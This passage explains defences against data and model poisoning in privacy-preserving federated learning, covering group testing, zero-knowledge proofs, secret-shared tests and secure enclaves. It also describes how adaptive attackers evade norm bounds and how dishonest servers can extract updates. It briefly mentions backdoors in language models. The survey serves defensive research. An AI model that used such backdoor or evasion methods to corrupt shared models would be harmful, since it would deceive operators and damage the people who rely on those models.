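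A server that never flagged anyone would score between 8 and 10 per cent on the same scale, depending on whether runs without attackers count. If Xhemrishi and colleagues calculated the scores exactly as they define them, FedGT makes about as many mistakes as that server, or more. But the server's mistakes are all missed attackers, whereas FedGT removes many attackers and also excludes honest clients. In most of the experiments, this improved the model. An operator who wants to protect a model can accept losing some honest clients, but one who wants to expel or sue a member of the federation can't accept wrongly flagging them.

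### When the test fails

*Every group contains an attacker.* With five attackers among 15 clients, a group of four has only a 15 per cent chance of containing no attacker, so on average 1.2 of the eight groups are clean. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that if all groups test positive, the server will flag every client. Their test can't produce that result, because it always labels the best cluster clean. If every group is contaminated, the server clears the least contaminated groups, including the attackers in them. If all groups are equally contaminated, they may form a single cluster, in which case the server clears every client.

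*Honest clients differ.* In a run on the skin images with no attackers, the model misclassified 25.9 per cent of melanomas as moles with plain averaging and about 16 per cent with either version of FedGT. The server had evidently excluded honest clients whose data biased the model towards moles. This also explains why FedGT did better in the table than a server given the attackers' identities. The false alarms helped here, but they could equally exclude the only hospital with a certain kind of patient.

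The harm was clearer when the threshold rule faced the untargeted attack. With three or more attackers, the rule sometimes excluded clients with typical data and kept those with unusual data, and it did worse than the geometric median. In the journal version, Xhemrishi and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 unevenly. The threshold rule still limited the targeted attack better than the other defences, but with three or five attackers, the gap between its result and the result with known attackers was wider than on evenly divided data. They attribute this gap to the test's assumption that honest clients behave alike, and they call for a new test.

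*The attack leaves validation accuracy unchanged.* FedGT's experiments include no backdoor with a secret trigger. Such a backdoor might still separate the groups along the first principal component, but the server uses only accuracy to decide which cluster is clean. If both clusters are equally accurate on ordinary images, that decision depends on chance differences on 100 examples, and the server could clear the attackers' groups and flag the honest ones.

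The server tests clients only once, so it misses a client that starts poisoning its data after the test. Xhemrishi and colleagues consider this unlikely among banks and hospitals, where they expect any data manipulation to happen before training starts. In the journal version, they also tried attackers who relabel their data in every round based on the current model's mistakes. FedGT beat the geometric median on CIFAR-10 and the skin images, but these attackers were already active during the test, so the experiment didn't cover attackers who wait. The server can repeat the test, but this adds overhead, and overlapping sums from different rounds weaken privacy late in training, as in Quality Inference.

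*There are many clients.* Each additional group doubles the number of states in the decoding calculation, so 12 groups allow 4,096 states and 100 groups allow more than 10³⁰. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest approximate methods for larger systems but did not test any.

Group size matters in large systems too. Larger groups give more privacy, but they are less likely to be free of attackers. The table shows the probability that a random group is clean, for different shares of attackers:

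| Group size | 0.01% attackers | 1% attackers | 10% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.96% | 96% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 35% |
| 37 | 99.6% | 69% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.004% | 0% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it plausible that 0.01 per cent of phones send edited updates. At that rate, even groups of 1,000 are usually clean, so an operator can protect privacy and still have clean groups to compare. However, one client among 1,000 hardly changes the sum unless its update is very large, so SAFELearning's test for oversized updates is well suited to groups of this size. In a federation of 15 hospitals, a single attacker is 7 per cent of the members, so the groups have to be small.

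### Regrouping over several rounds

FedGT fixes all its groups before the first result. *SMTFL* (2025) describes a server that regroups clients as it learns more. The server judges each group's summed gradient by its effect on the model's performance and gives every member the same score. One bad result carries only a mild penalty, because poor data or normal fluctuations can cause it. In later rounds, the server can put three suspects from one group into three different groups.

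By a rough calculation, three rounds of random regrouping could usually identify an attacker. If 15 clients train in groups of three and one is malicious, each honest client has a 2 in 14, or one in seven, chance of sharing a group with the attacker. The chance that a particular honest client does so three times in a row is one in 343. If every group test were correct, the attacker would be the only client with three bad results at least 95 per cent of the time. Deliberately separating the suspects should identify the attacker even faster.

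The server needs several rounds for this, so an attacker who poisons only one round leaves a single bad result, which applies equally to everyone in the group. The sums also overlap across rounds, which poses the same privacy risk late in training as repeating FedGT's test.

In the reputation system of Assumpcao and Villas, by contrast, the server selects the clients with the highest reputations, so the suspects from a bad round tend to be left out of the next rounds together. This protects the model but provides little evidence about which of them was to blame.

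## EIFFeL and ACORN: proving that a hidden update is within limits

FedGT infers from group sums which clients are malicious, and it often flags honest ones. A zero-knowledge proof is a more direct check, because it lets a client show that its hidden update satisfies a public condition while revealing nothing else about the update. The server then adds up only the updates with valid proofs. The usual condition is a norm bound, which Sun and colleagues tested but had no efficient way to enforce under secure aggregation.

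In the earlier example with masks, nothing stopped client C from entering 50 instead of 20, or 90 to subtract 10 from the total. If every client had to prove that its value lay between 0 and 25, both lies would fail, but C could still enter 25 instead of 20.

### How clients check one another in EIFFeL

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server choose any condition that can be written as a series of additions and multiplications. Its proof technique comes from Prio, a telemetry system in which several independent servers do the checking. EIFFeL has only one server, so the clients check one another.

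First, the server publishes the condition on a bulletin board, a public log that nobody can alter afterwards. Each client then splits every entry of its update into shares, one for each client, and posts them encrypted. For example, with seven clients, at most one of them malicious, client A might share the number 20 by picking a random line with height 20 at position 0, such as 20 + 3x. It gives the other six clients the line's heights at positions 1 to 6, which are 23, 26, 29, 32, 35 and 38. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the 20. In the real protocol, a single share reveals nothing because the arithmetic wraps around, as it does for the masks. To withstand m colluding clients, the protocol replaces the line with a curve that takes m + 1 points to determine.

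The other clients have to check the condition using only their shares. They can add hidden numbers by each adding their own shares, but multiplying hidden numbers takes extra messages. The client that made the update therefore does the multiplications itself and sends shares of the results, which the others check all at once.

Suppose an update has two entries, 3 and 4, and the condition limits its squared length. The client has to show that 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 4 = 16. The line f(x) = x + 2 gives the entries, with f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 4. Its square, h(x) = (x + 2)², gives the products, with h(1) = 9 and h(2) = 16. The client distributes shares of h before the server announces a random position r. The clients then test whether h(r) equals f(r)². At r = 10, for example, both are 144.

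Suppose a cheating client's second entry is 40, and it claims that 40 × 40 is 16. Its line is f(x) = 37x − 34, and its false h has to pass through 9 and 16. The false h and the true square of f are different quadratic curves, so they can agree at two positions at most. The client has to commit to h before learning r, which in the experiments could be any of about 70 million billion positions. Even with tens of thousands of multiplications to check, a false proof had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

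Each client posts its share of this test's result and its share of the condition's outcome. The server learns from these shares only whether the update passed. Finally, every client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the total to the server. If B shares the number 7 using the line 7 + 5x, the sums of A's and B's shares lie on the line 27 + 8x, so the server can recover 27 without learning either number.

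### Verifiers who lie

A malicious client can post a false share of a test result to make an honest update fail. In the example with seven clients, the six shares of a result should all lie on one line. If one is false, the other five still do, so the server can ignore the odd one out. EIFFeL does the same for larger groups with an error-correcting code. It guarantees a correct result with m malicious clients out of n if

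m < ⌊(n − 1) / 3⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 clients, this allows up to 32 malicious ones. If the malicious share is between a third and a half, EIFFeL can detect bad updates but not remove them.

A client can also send invalid shares or falsely accuse another client of sending them. Each client publishes check values with its shares so that recipients can test what they receive. At most m clients are malicious, so if more than m accuse the same sender, at least one accuser is honest, and the server excludes the sender. If m or fewer accuse it, the sender has to publish the disputed shares for everyone to test. False accusations against an honest sender reveal only shares that the malicious clients already held, which are too few to reconstruct the update. A client that accuses more than m others must have accused someone honest, so the server excludes it as well.

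The server can't quietly drop an honest client either. The shares of the test results are on the bulletin board, so the client can show that its update passed, and the others then abandon the round. But EIFFeL relies on the server not to accept invalid updates. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a server has no reason to accept them, because it wants a good model.

A failed proof is much better evidence than a suspicious group in FedGT. It identifies a single client, and an honest client can avoid failing unexpectedly by testing its update against the public condition before sending it.

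### What the 2.4 seconds cover

EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round to check and add up updates from 100 clients, ten of them malicious, while training a model on MNIST. The model became as accurate as one trained without poisoning.

This model has 60,000 parameters, but the clients compressed their updates to 1,000 numbers before running the protocol. They used random projection, which replaces the entries with a smaller number of random combinations and roughly preserves lengths and angles. The compression did little harm on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the clients compressed updates from 273,000 entries to 10,000, and accuracy fell by about 7 per cent. Each round took 20.5 seconds and 132 MB of traffic per client. The clients ran on a cloud server, and a phone would probably be slower.

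Traffic grows in proportion to the number of entries, at about 13 kilobytes per entry in these tests. At that rate, McMahan and colleagues' digit model, which has 1.66 million parameters, would require about 22 GB per client per round without compression. For a fixed percentage of malicious clients, traffic also grows with the square of the number of clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest dividing larger populations into groups of about 250.

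### ACORN: adding proofs to the masks

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this traffic by keeping the masks of ordinary secure aggregation. Each client sends its masked update with two commitments, one to the update and one to its total mask. Each commitment is 256 bits, however long the update is. The client then proves that the masked update is the sum of the committed update and the committed mask, that every entry lies in the allowed range, and that the update satisfies any further condition, such as a norm bound.

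The range proof relies on squares never being negative. A whole number x lies between 0 and 15 exactly when x(15 − x) is not negative. In that case, multiplying the product by 4 and adding 1 always gives a sum of three whole-number squares. For x = 5, the result is 201, which is 14² + 2² + 1². The client proves that it knows three whole numbers whose squares add up to the result, without revealing them. For x = 20, the result is −399, which no sum of squares can equal in ordinary arithmetic.

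But in arithmetic that wraps around, −399 also stands for a large positive number, so the client must also prove that none of the numbers involved is large enough to wrap around. A rough limit is enough, so this second proof takes much less computation than an exact one. A technique called Bulletproofs combines all these statements into one proof and compresses it by repeatedly halving the lists of numbers in it, so doubling the length of the update adds only a small fixed amount to the proof's length.

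Checking only a sample of the entries would take less work, and an earlier system did so in its experiments. Bell and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt a model by making large changes to one or a few entries. If the server checks 1 per cent of the entries, it will miss a single bad entry 99 times out of 100.

A client could also cheat by using a false mask. In the example with three clients, C's masks add up to 61 on the clock of 100. Suppose C commits to its true value of 20 but uses a mask of 91. Its message is then 11, the same as if it had entered 50, and its proofs about the value and the message are both valid. But the three clients' masks now add up to 30 instead of 0. ACORN prevents this by having the clients jointly prove that their committed masks add up to the total that the server removes.

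For an update of 250,000 entries of 16 bits each, a client needs just under 80 seconds of computation on a laptop. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower on average, so it would need about four minutes. The proofs add little traffic. In complete training runs they increased it by at most 5 per cent, but their effect on computing time varied:

| Model | Parameters | Client time per round without proofs | With a norm bound |
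|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 6.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, large | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 100.3 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 284.6 s | 519.9 s |

These times include local training, which took so long for the text model that the proofs less than doubled the total. For the small CIFAR-10 model, the proofs multiplied the total by 21.

Bell and colleagues measured these costs for ACORN-detect, which abandons the round if any check fails, so one malicious client can waste everyone's work. If the server selects 500 clients and 0.01 per cent of the population is malicious, about 5 per cent of rounds include at least one malicious client. If 1 per cent is malicious, over 99 per cent of rounds do.

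A second version, ACORN-robust, can remove a cheating client and finish the round. Neighbouring clients commit separately to the masks they share, so a mismatch exposes cheating as long as one of the two is honest. Extra steps handle pairs in which both are malicious. For 1,000 clients and updates of about 262,000 entries, Bell and colleagues estimate traffic of 1.35 MB per client to tolerate 5 per cent malicious clients, and 14 MB to tolerate a third. They did not measure the protocol's computing time, and they proved it secure only against a server that follows the protocol.

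RoFL (Lycklama and colleagues, 2023) also uses Bulletproofs to prove limits on the range and length of updates. According to Bell and colleagues, it needs a separate commitment for every entry, so an update of 262,000 entries requires 51 MB of traffic, 48 times as much as sending it openly. ACORN-detect needs about 1 MB for an update of that size. Bell and colleagues extrapolate that EIFFeL would need 240 GB per client with 1,000 clients. But EIFFeL removes a bad update, while RoFL and ACORN-detect have to abandon the round.

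### Using other clients' data to test an update

The conditions so far concern an update's size or direction. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether an update improves the model. Clients split their updates and a few of their training examples into shares and send them to a small group of computing parties, most of which must be honest. The parties then use secure multi-party computation, a set of methods for calculating with hidden values, to run each client's model on other clients' examples. Nobody learns the examples, the individual updates or their scores.

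Suppose there are 100 clients, ten of them malicious. SLVR tests each client's model on data from 21 randomly chosen clients and measures how much more accurate the model is than the previous combined model. For each model, it drops the five highest and five lowest results and averages the other 11. The sum includes the updates from the 90 clients with the best averages, provided those updates also satisfy a norm bound.

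SLVR's check resembles BaFFLe's vote, but it tests one client's model instead of the combined one. It also has a built-in false alarm rate. If the operator allows for ten attackers and there are none, SLVR still discards ten honest updates per round, probably from the clients whose data differ most from everyone else's.

Getting this extra information takes a lot of time and data transfer. Choi and colleagues simulated three computing parties on one laptop, with 20 clients and ten test examples from each. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, the accuracy check took about seven minutes over a fast local network and 58 minutes over a slower one. The parties could run the norm check at the same time, but it alone transferred 9.6 GB.

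| System | What it checks | Who checks | After a failed check | Reported cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Range or length | Server | Round stops | 51 MB per client for 262,000 entries | 262,000 entries in the figures Bell and colleagues cite |
| EIFFeL | Any condition made of additions and multiplications | Other clients, with the server | Update removed | 20.5 s per round and 132 MB per client for 10,000 entries | 273,000 parameters, compressed to 10,000 |
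| ACORN-detect | Range or length | Server, with a joint proof for the masks | Round stops | 76 s and 0.8 MB per client for 262,000 entries | 818,000 parameters in training; about 1 million entries in speed tests |
| SLVR | Length and accuracy on other clients' data | Separate computing parties | Update left out | 58 minutes for 20 clients on the slower network | About 11 million parameters, in speed tests |

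These models are far smaller than current language models. Kaneko's backdoor experiments in 2026 used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. ACORN-detect needs 296 seconds on a laptop for about a million 16-bit entries. At that rate, a client would need about 23 days per round to prove a limit on 7 billion entries.

Clients that fine-tune a language model together usually send far less. In the earlier LoRA example, each adapted matrix required about 65,000 numbers, so a client adapting 64 such matrices would send about 4.2 million. At the same speed, ACORN-detect would take about 20 minutes on a laptop and an hour on a phone, with about 14 MB of traffic. That could be acceptable for companies or hospitals that train overnight, but probably not for most phones. A condition that limits each LoRA matrix separately also may not stop the attack of Dong and colleagues, in which two harmless-looking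 matrices have a harmful product.

### Harmful updates within the limit

A valid proof doesn't show that a client trained on real data, or trained at all, because a client can send random numbers and truthfully prove that they are within the limit. The one-in-a-trillion error rate in EIFFeL is the chance that an update that breaks the rule still passes. It is not the rate at which EIFFeL misses poisoned updates, because poisoned updates can obey the rule, and how many do depends on which rule is used.

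A norm bound works best against model replacement, because that attack needs an oversized update. According to Bell and colleagues, Lycklama and colleagues found norm bounds useful but "not a silver bullet", because attackers who took part continuously could still plant backdoors for rare inputs.

Choi and colleagues show that a norm bound can also fail against attackers who only want to ruin the model. They tested simple attacks, such as reversing an update or adding noise, and an adaptive attack that searches for the most harmful update the defence will accept. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious. The table gives the model's accuracy after 500 rounds, in per cent, for a norm bound based on the median length of the previous round's updates and for the accuracy-based version of SLVR:

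| Dataset | Norm bound, simple attacks | Norm bound, adaptive attack | SLVR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.0–98.3 | 88.3 | 97.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.7–87.3 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.5–93.2 | 19.8 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 77.8–79.1 | 21.8 | 73.3 |

Against SLVR, the malicious clients could also give each other perfect scores and honest clients the worst possible ones, without having to find examples that would produce those scores. SLVR still did well, although it had the advantage of being given the number of malicious clients.

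The other conditions also failed to protect the model. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had used two of them in EIFFeL. One compares an update with an update computed from public data, and the other compares it with the direction of the last combined update. Under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, these two left accuracy at 29 and 22 per cent. A more flexible proof system therefore helps only if someone can find a better condition to prove.

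These results look much worse than those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that a norm bound limited the loss to less than 1 point with 1 per cent of clients malicious. Choi and colleagues assumed 10 per cent, so more attackers could push in the same direction, and they designed their adaptive attack to exploit the defence. Their figures are more relevant to a small federation with several dishonest members than to one with a billion phones.

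### Choosing the limit when honest updates vary

The limit has to be tight enough to restrain attackers and loose enough to accept updates from honest clients with unusual data. A range limit on each entry of the update is weak by itself, because small changes add up over many entries. If each of a million entries can be as large as 0.01, the whole update can reach a length of 10.

In EIFFeL, the server computes the limit from clean public data. For the experiments, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set aside 10,000 random examples from each training set, so the public data closely matched the clients' data. An operator may have no such sample, and a sample may become outdated.

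The server can also set the limit to the median length of recent updates multiplied by a constant. Even if ten of 100 clients send extremely long updates, the median moves only from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the honest lengths. The constant is needed because about half of honest updates are longer than the median. A larger constant accepts more honest updates but also lets attackers send longer ones. The server has to find the median without seeing individual lengths, which SLVR does by multi-party computation.

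Choi and colleagues tested what happens when honest clients' data change. The test began with 100 clients holding handwritten digits from MNIST. At intervals, 20 clients switched to SVHN's photos of house numbers, or 20 new clients joined with such photos. Limits computed from the original digits rejected every update from the clients with photos, because training on the new data produced much longer updates. The median-based limit also tended to reject them. These rejections are all false alarms by the definition used here, and they excluded the clients whose data the model most needed.

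SLVR adapted much better because the clients with photos also supplied examples for the accuracy test. But Choi and colleagues turned off its norm bound for this experiment, and the best results they reported against attacks were with both checks on. They did not test whether one configuration could handle an attack and a change in the data at the same time.

An honest client can avoid rejection by shrinking its update to the permitted length before proving that it is within the limit, as in the norm bound of Sun and colleagues, but its data then have less influence. If the update was three times the permitted length, it contributes a third of the change it would otherwise have made. An attacker can still use the full permitted length in every round.

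## RFLPA and later systems: comparing individual updates without revealing them

EIFFeL and ACORN use proofs to enforce a fixed limit, which doesn't distinguish an honest update from a harmful one of the same length. To distinguish them, a server has to compare each update with something else, such as the other clients' updates or one it computed itself. Researchers first developed such tests for servers that can read every update. Several newer systems keep the updates hidden from the server by computing on secret shares or encrypted numbers, or by running the test in protected hardware.

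### Distance, angle and a set of six statistics

Krum looks for the update with the closest neighbours. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, define it for n clients, at most f of them malicious. For each update uᵢ, the server calculates the squared distance to every other update and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest:

score(uᵢ) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

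The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round, and the server discards the rest. With ten clients and f = 2, each score uses the distances to six neighbours. If two attackers send identical updates, each of their scores still includes the distances to five honest updates, which are large if the attackers' update is far from the honest ones.

FLTrust compares each update with a reference instead. The server trains the current model on a small, clean dataset of its own, which gives a reference update u₀. Each client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

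wᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · u₀ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u₀‖))

The server rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes the weighted average. In an invented example with two parameters, the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5:

| Client | Update | Cosine | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| B | (0, 50) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0, 5) |
| C | (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |
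| D | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | (4, −3) |

The weighted average is (2.18, 3.91), close to the reference, while the plain average is (−5.5, 2.5). Client C, which pushed in the opposite direction, has no influence. Client B no longer gains from the length of its update but keeps most of its weight, so an attacker who can guess the reference's rough direction can still steer the model a little. Client D may be an honest participant with unusual data.

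FLTrust doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, and it can work even if most of them are. It is especially good at removing random noise because, with 1.6 million parameters, a random update is almost at right angles to any reference, with a typical cosine of about 0.0008.

MESAS, a defence from 2023, makes it harder for an attacker to pass by imitating only one property of honest updates. According to Kasyap and colleagues, it calculates six statistics for each update: its angle and distance from a reference, the variance of its entries, their minimum and maximum, and a count of how many parameters increased. It then tests for significant deviations and uses clustering to separate suspicious clients from the rest. An attacker has to keep all six statistics within the honest range, but using more tests also raises the chance of flagging an honest client. If each of six tests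 had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and the results were independent, 26 per cent of honest clients would fail at least one.

### The angle test on secret shares

*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) runs FLTrust's test without showing the server any update. As in EIFFeL, each client splits its update into shares for the other clients. Each curve in RFLPA hides several numbers (ten in the experiments) instead of one as in EIFFeL, so the clients send far fewer shares.

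The server first computes the reference from its own data. It gives the clients the reference's length and secret shares of its entries. Each client trains, scales its update to that length, and sends encrypted shares of the update to the other clients through the server. Digital signatures stop the server from altering these shares.

The clients then multiply their shares to get shares of each update's dot product with the reference and of its squared length. Because each curve hides several numbers, the server would recover a list of subtotals from these shares instead of a single dot product. In the example above, A's dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. If the server received the two products of 12 separately, it could divide them by its own 3 and 4 to recover A's update. The clients therefore share their intermediate results once more and add up the subtotals before the server receives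 anything.

The server recovers one dot product and one squared length per client from the final shares. It checks that no update is longer than the reference, calculates the weights and sends them to the clients. Each client returns the weighted sum of the shares it holds, and the server recovers the weighted average from these sums.

As in EIFFeL, an error-correcting code deals with wrong shares from malicious clients. It can repair up to E of them if S clients have dropped out, as long as

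S + 2E + d + 1 ≤ n

where d is the degree of the curves. With the settings in the experiments, n = 100 and d = 40, the server can correct 29 wrong shares if everyone responds but only 19 if 20 clients drop out.

### Cost and accuracy compared with BREA

RFLPA's main baseline is BREA, an earlier system that runs a Krum-like distance test on secret-shared updates. For a digit model with 1.6 million parameters, RFLPA used about 82.5 MB of traffic per client with either 300 or 600 clients in a round. BREA used 1,910 MB per client with 300 clients and 3,814 MB with 600. When Mai and colleagues replaced RFLPA's angle test with Krum, traffic stayed between 80 and 90 MB, so the saving comes from packing the shares rather than from a simpler test.

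Computing time is a bigger obstacle. With 100 clients, each one needed 3.4 minutes per round, compared with 45 minutes for BREA. With 400 clients, each needed 43 minutes, compared with almost five hours. These times come from a 16-core server, and a phone would probably take longer.

Mai and colleagues divided each dataset among 10,000 clients, selected 100 per round and gave the server 200 clean examples. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

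| Attack | Share of attackers | Plain averaging | BREA | RFLPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76 | 70 | 74 |
| Random noise | 10% | 14 | 69 | 70 |
| Random noise | 30% | 13 | 68 | 69 |
| Swapped labels | 10% | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Swapped labels | 30% | 59 | 65 | 69 |

RFLPA prevented the collapse caused by noise, but the noise was extreme, with a standard deviation of 200 per entry. When 10 per cent of clients swapped their labels, plain averaging did slightly better than either defence.

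RFLPA also withstood Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor attack, which relies on enlarged updates, as expected given that RFLPA rescales every update. With 30 per cent attackers, the model correctly classified 69 per cent of images carrying the trigger, compared with 19 per cent under plain averaging. None of the attacks tested was designed to pass the angle test, which client B's update passes in the example.

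### Three faster systems from 2025 and 2026

Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, which takes a lot of time and communication to compute when the updates are hidden. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called ABBR. Each client splits its update between two servers. To measure distances, the servers have to multiply hidden numbers, and they must exchange messages for each multiplication. For 32 clients and an image model with 11 million parameters, an ordinary version of Multi-Krum took over four hours and 16 terabytes of traffic to filter one round.

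ABBR shortens the updates before measuring them. Both servers generate the same random table of +1s and −1s and use it to combine each update's 11 million entries into 2,332 sums. Each server can do this with its own shares, without sending anything. The shorter lists preserve nearly all squared distances to within 10 per cent. Filtering then took 132 seconds and 3.7 GB. ABBR uses the shortened updates only for filtering and adds up the accepted updates in full. EIFFeL's experiments also used random projection, but the compressed updates went into the model.

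Errors in the distances could let a malicious update through, so the servers also shrink any accepted update longer than the median to the length of the shortest one. Zhang and colleagues report almost the same protection as without compression. However, honest clients whose updates are longer than the median may end up with much less influence than those just below it.

Kasyap and colleagues' system, PRoVeFL, uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Decryption requires all the servers, so one honest server can block it. Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the clients multiply their updates by a secret random factor that changes every round. The servers calculate the distances or products under encryption, then decrypt the results and sort them. If the factor is 7, squared distances of 4 and 9 become 196 and 441, which are in the same order. The servers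 also check one another's calculations.

With 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, enforcing a simple limit on the size of each entry took each client 0.7 seconds and 20 MB. ELSA, an earlier two-server system, needed 38 seconds and 258 MB. More complex tests needed more traffic, even with fewer parameters. With 200 clients and 100,000 parameters, PRoVeFL required 0.5 GB for FLTrust and 26 GB for Krum.

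Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, replace the hand-written test with a classifier. They generate sample updates, some honest and some from simulated attacks, and train the classifier to tell them apart. The server then runs it on encrypted updates and uses the output to cancel the suspicious ones. Kerkouche and colleagues also learned to recognise attacks from sample updates, but they had only sums to work with. Bendoukha and colleagues report that their classifier identifies malicious updates with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy. The abstract gives a time of 9 to 26 seconds for a complete aggregation, but the introduction gives 3 to 7.

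As with BaFFLe's alarms, most removals would be mistakes if attackers were rare. If the classifier misjudged 6 per cent of honest updates and 6 per cent of malicious ones, and 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious, it would remove more than 600 honest updates for every malicious one.

### What the scores give away

Mai and colleagues prove that the server learns nothing from RFLPA except the weights and the weighted average. The server sees only one number per client, not the 1.6 million hidden entries, but it chooses what that number measures. A dishonest server could use a reference that is nonzero in only one entry, and the dot product would then reveal that entry of every client's rescaled update. In the keyboard models that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, one entry can show whether the phone's owner typed a particular word. The clients receive the reference only as secret shares,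 so they can't detect this.

The weights can also expose a complete update, because if one client has a positive weight and everyone else has zero, the weighted average is that client's rescaled update. Clients receive the list of weights and could refuse such a round, but the published algorithm doesn't include this check. Even an honest server learns which clients repeatedly get low scores, much as it does from Quality Inference.

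PRoVeFL reveals more. For FLTrust, the servers decrypt each client entry multiplied by the matching reference entry and by the same secret factor r. They know the reference, so they can divide by it, which in the example leaves 4r and 3r for client A. They don't know r, but the ratio of 4 to 3 tells them the update's direction, and only its length stays hidden. Kasyap and colleagues argue for the privacy of each entry separately, which doesn't rule out learning the ratios between entries.

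A malicious client working with a server could also estimate r by dividing a masked result by its own known value. Kasyap and colleagues add a small random amount to each result to prevent exact recovery. But that amount must be small enough to keep the results in order, so a close estimate of r is probably still possible.

With Krum, hiding the updates can't protect the selected client, because the result of the round is that client's update. The servers know whose it is, since they selected it by its score. ABBR reveals much less. Its servers see the factor by which they shrink each accepted update, and from two of these factors they can calculate how much longer one update was than the other. Zhang and colleagues say the factors can be hidden too, with some extra overhead.

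### Tests inside protected hardware

A secure enclave is an area of a processor that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, can't read. The processor can also prove to a remote client which program is running there (remote attestation). Clients can therefore send encrypted updates to a server's enclave, where the program decrypts them, can run any test on them, and releases only the combined model. This avoids most of the overhead of secret sharing and homomorphic encryption.

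*CrowdGuard* (2022) puts enclaves on the clients as well. A validating client's enclave receives the other clients' models and runs them on that client's data, but the client can't inspect them. The test measures how neurons in the hidden layers respond, whereas BaFFLe counts wrong answers. The reasoning is that an attacker can keep the final answers normal but can't add a backdoor without changing some neurons. The server clusters the clients' verdicts to limit the effect of dishonest ones.

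In many varied experiments, including some with uneven data, CrowdGuard flagged every poisoned model and no benign ones. Validating 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average. The design assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, both overall and in each round. It is intended mainly for institutions such as hospitals, which can be expected to have suitable machines. Its analysis of neurons also has limits, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors in certain simple networks can remain undetected even when all the parameters are inspected.

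An intact enclave doesn't guarantee privacy if a dishonest operator controls everything around it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, describe how the operator can block some of the incoming messages or restart the enclave from an older saved state. Suppose the enclave averages the values from the first section, 12, 7 and 20, and releases 13. The operator then restores the earlier state, blocks client C's message and gets an average of 9.5. From the two averages, it can calculate C's value:

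3 × 13 − 2 × 9.5 = 20

The same trick works on whole updates if it is repeated once for each client. The operator can also manipulate the model by leaving out honest clients. Wu and colleagues simulated a server that excluded every client with photos of trucks, and the resulting model recognised trucks poorly. No test of individual updates can detect this, because every update that reaches the enclave is honest.

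DIST-FL prevents both attacks by using several servers with enclaves. The servers record each aggregation result in a shared log that no single server can rewind, and aggregation starts only after a majority of them have confirmed which updates they received. Wu and colleagues tested the system with 50 cloud machines and up to 3,400 clients. It doesn't include a new test for poisoning, and they expect standard tests such as Krum, run inside the enclave, to deal with malicious clients.

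They also examined earlier enclave designs, including one from Google that uses several servers and a similar log. They concluded that Google's design prevents replayed aggregation but not the selective exclusion of clients. They assessed only the design and didn't establish whether Google uses it in production.

All these systems hide updates from a server, but each requires trust in something else:

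| System | What clients have to trust for privacy | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| RFLPA | No more than about 30% of clients collude; the server chooses an honest reference and honest weights | Clean, representative data on the server |
| PRoVeFL | At least one server is honest; masked results reveal little | Depends on the test |
| ABBR | Two servers follow the protocol and don't collude | More than half of the clients are honest |
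| CrowdGuard | Enclaves on the server and on other clients | More than half of the clients are honest |
| DIST-FL | Enclaves and a majority of servers | Depends on the test |

Trusting an enclave means trusting the processor's manufacturer and the attested program, and assuming that nobody can infer the enclave's contents from side channels such as timing or memory access. Wu and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their analysis and rely on the processor's own protections.

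### Why honest minorities look like attackers

Like FedGT, most of these tests can wrongly flag honest clients with unusual data as attackers, a weakness Bendoukha and colleagues also point out. How this happens depends on the test.

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and three of them treat only children. With f = 2, Krum scores each hospital's update by adding up the distances to its six nearest neighbours. Each of the seven general hospitals has six similar neighbours, but a children's hospital has only two, so its score includes four large distances. If the two groups' updates are far apart, Krum always selects an update from a general hospital, and the children's data never influence the model.

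FLTrust can make the same mistake if the reference data contain too few unusual cases. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random sample of 200 examples contains two of them on average, and 13 per cent of such samples contain none. The reference is then a poor guide to which changes would help that group, and its clients may get a weight of zero, like client D. A larger sample would help, but Bendoukha and colleagues object that a server with representative data of its own may not need federated learning.

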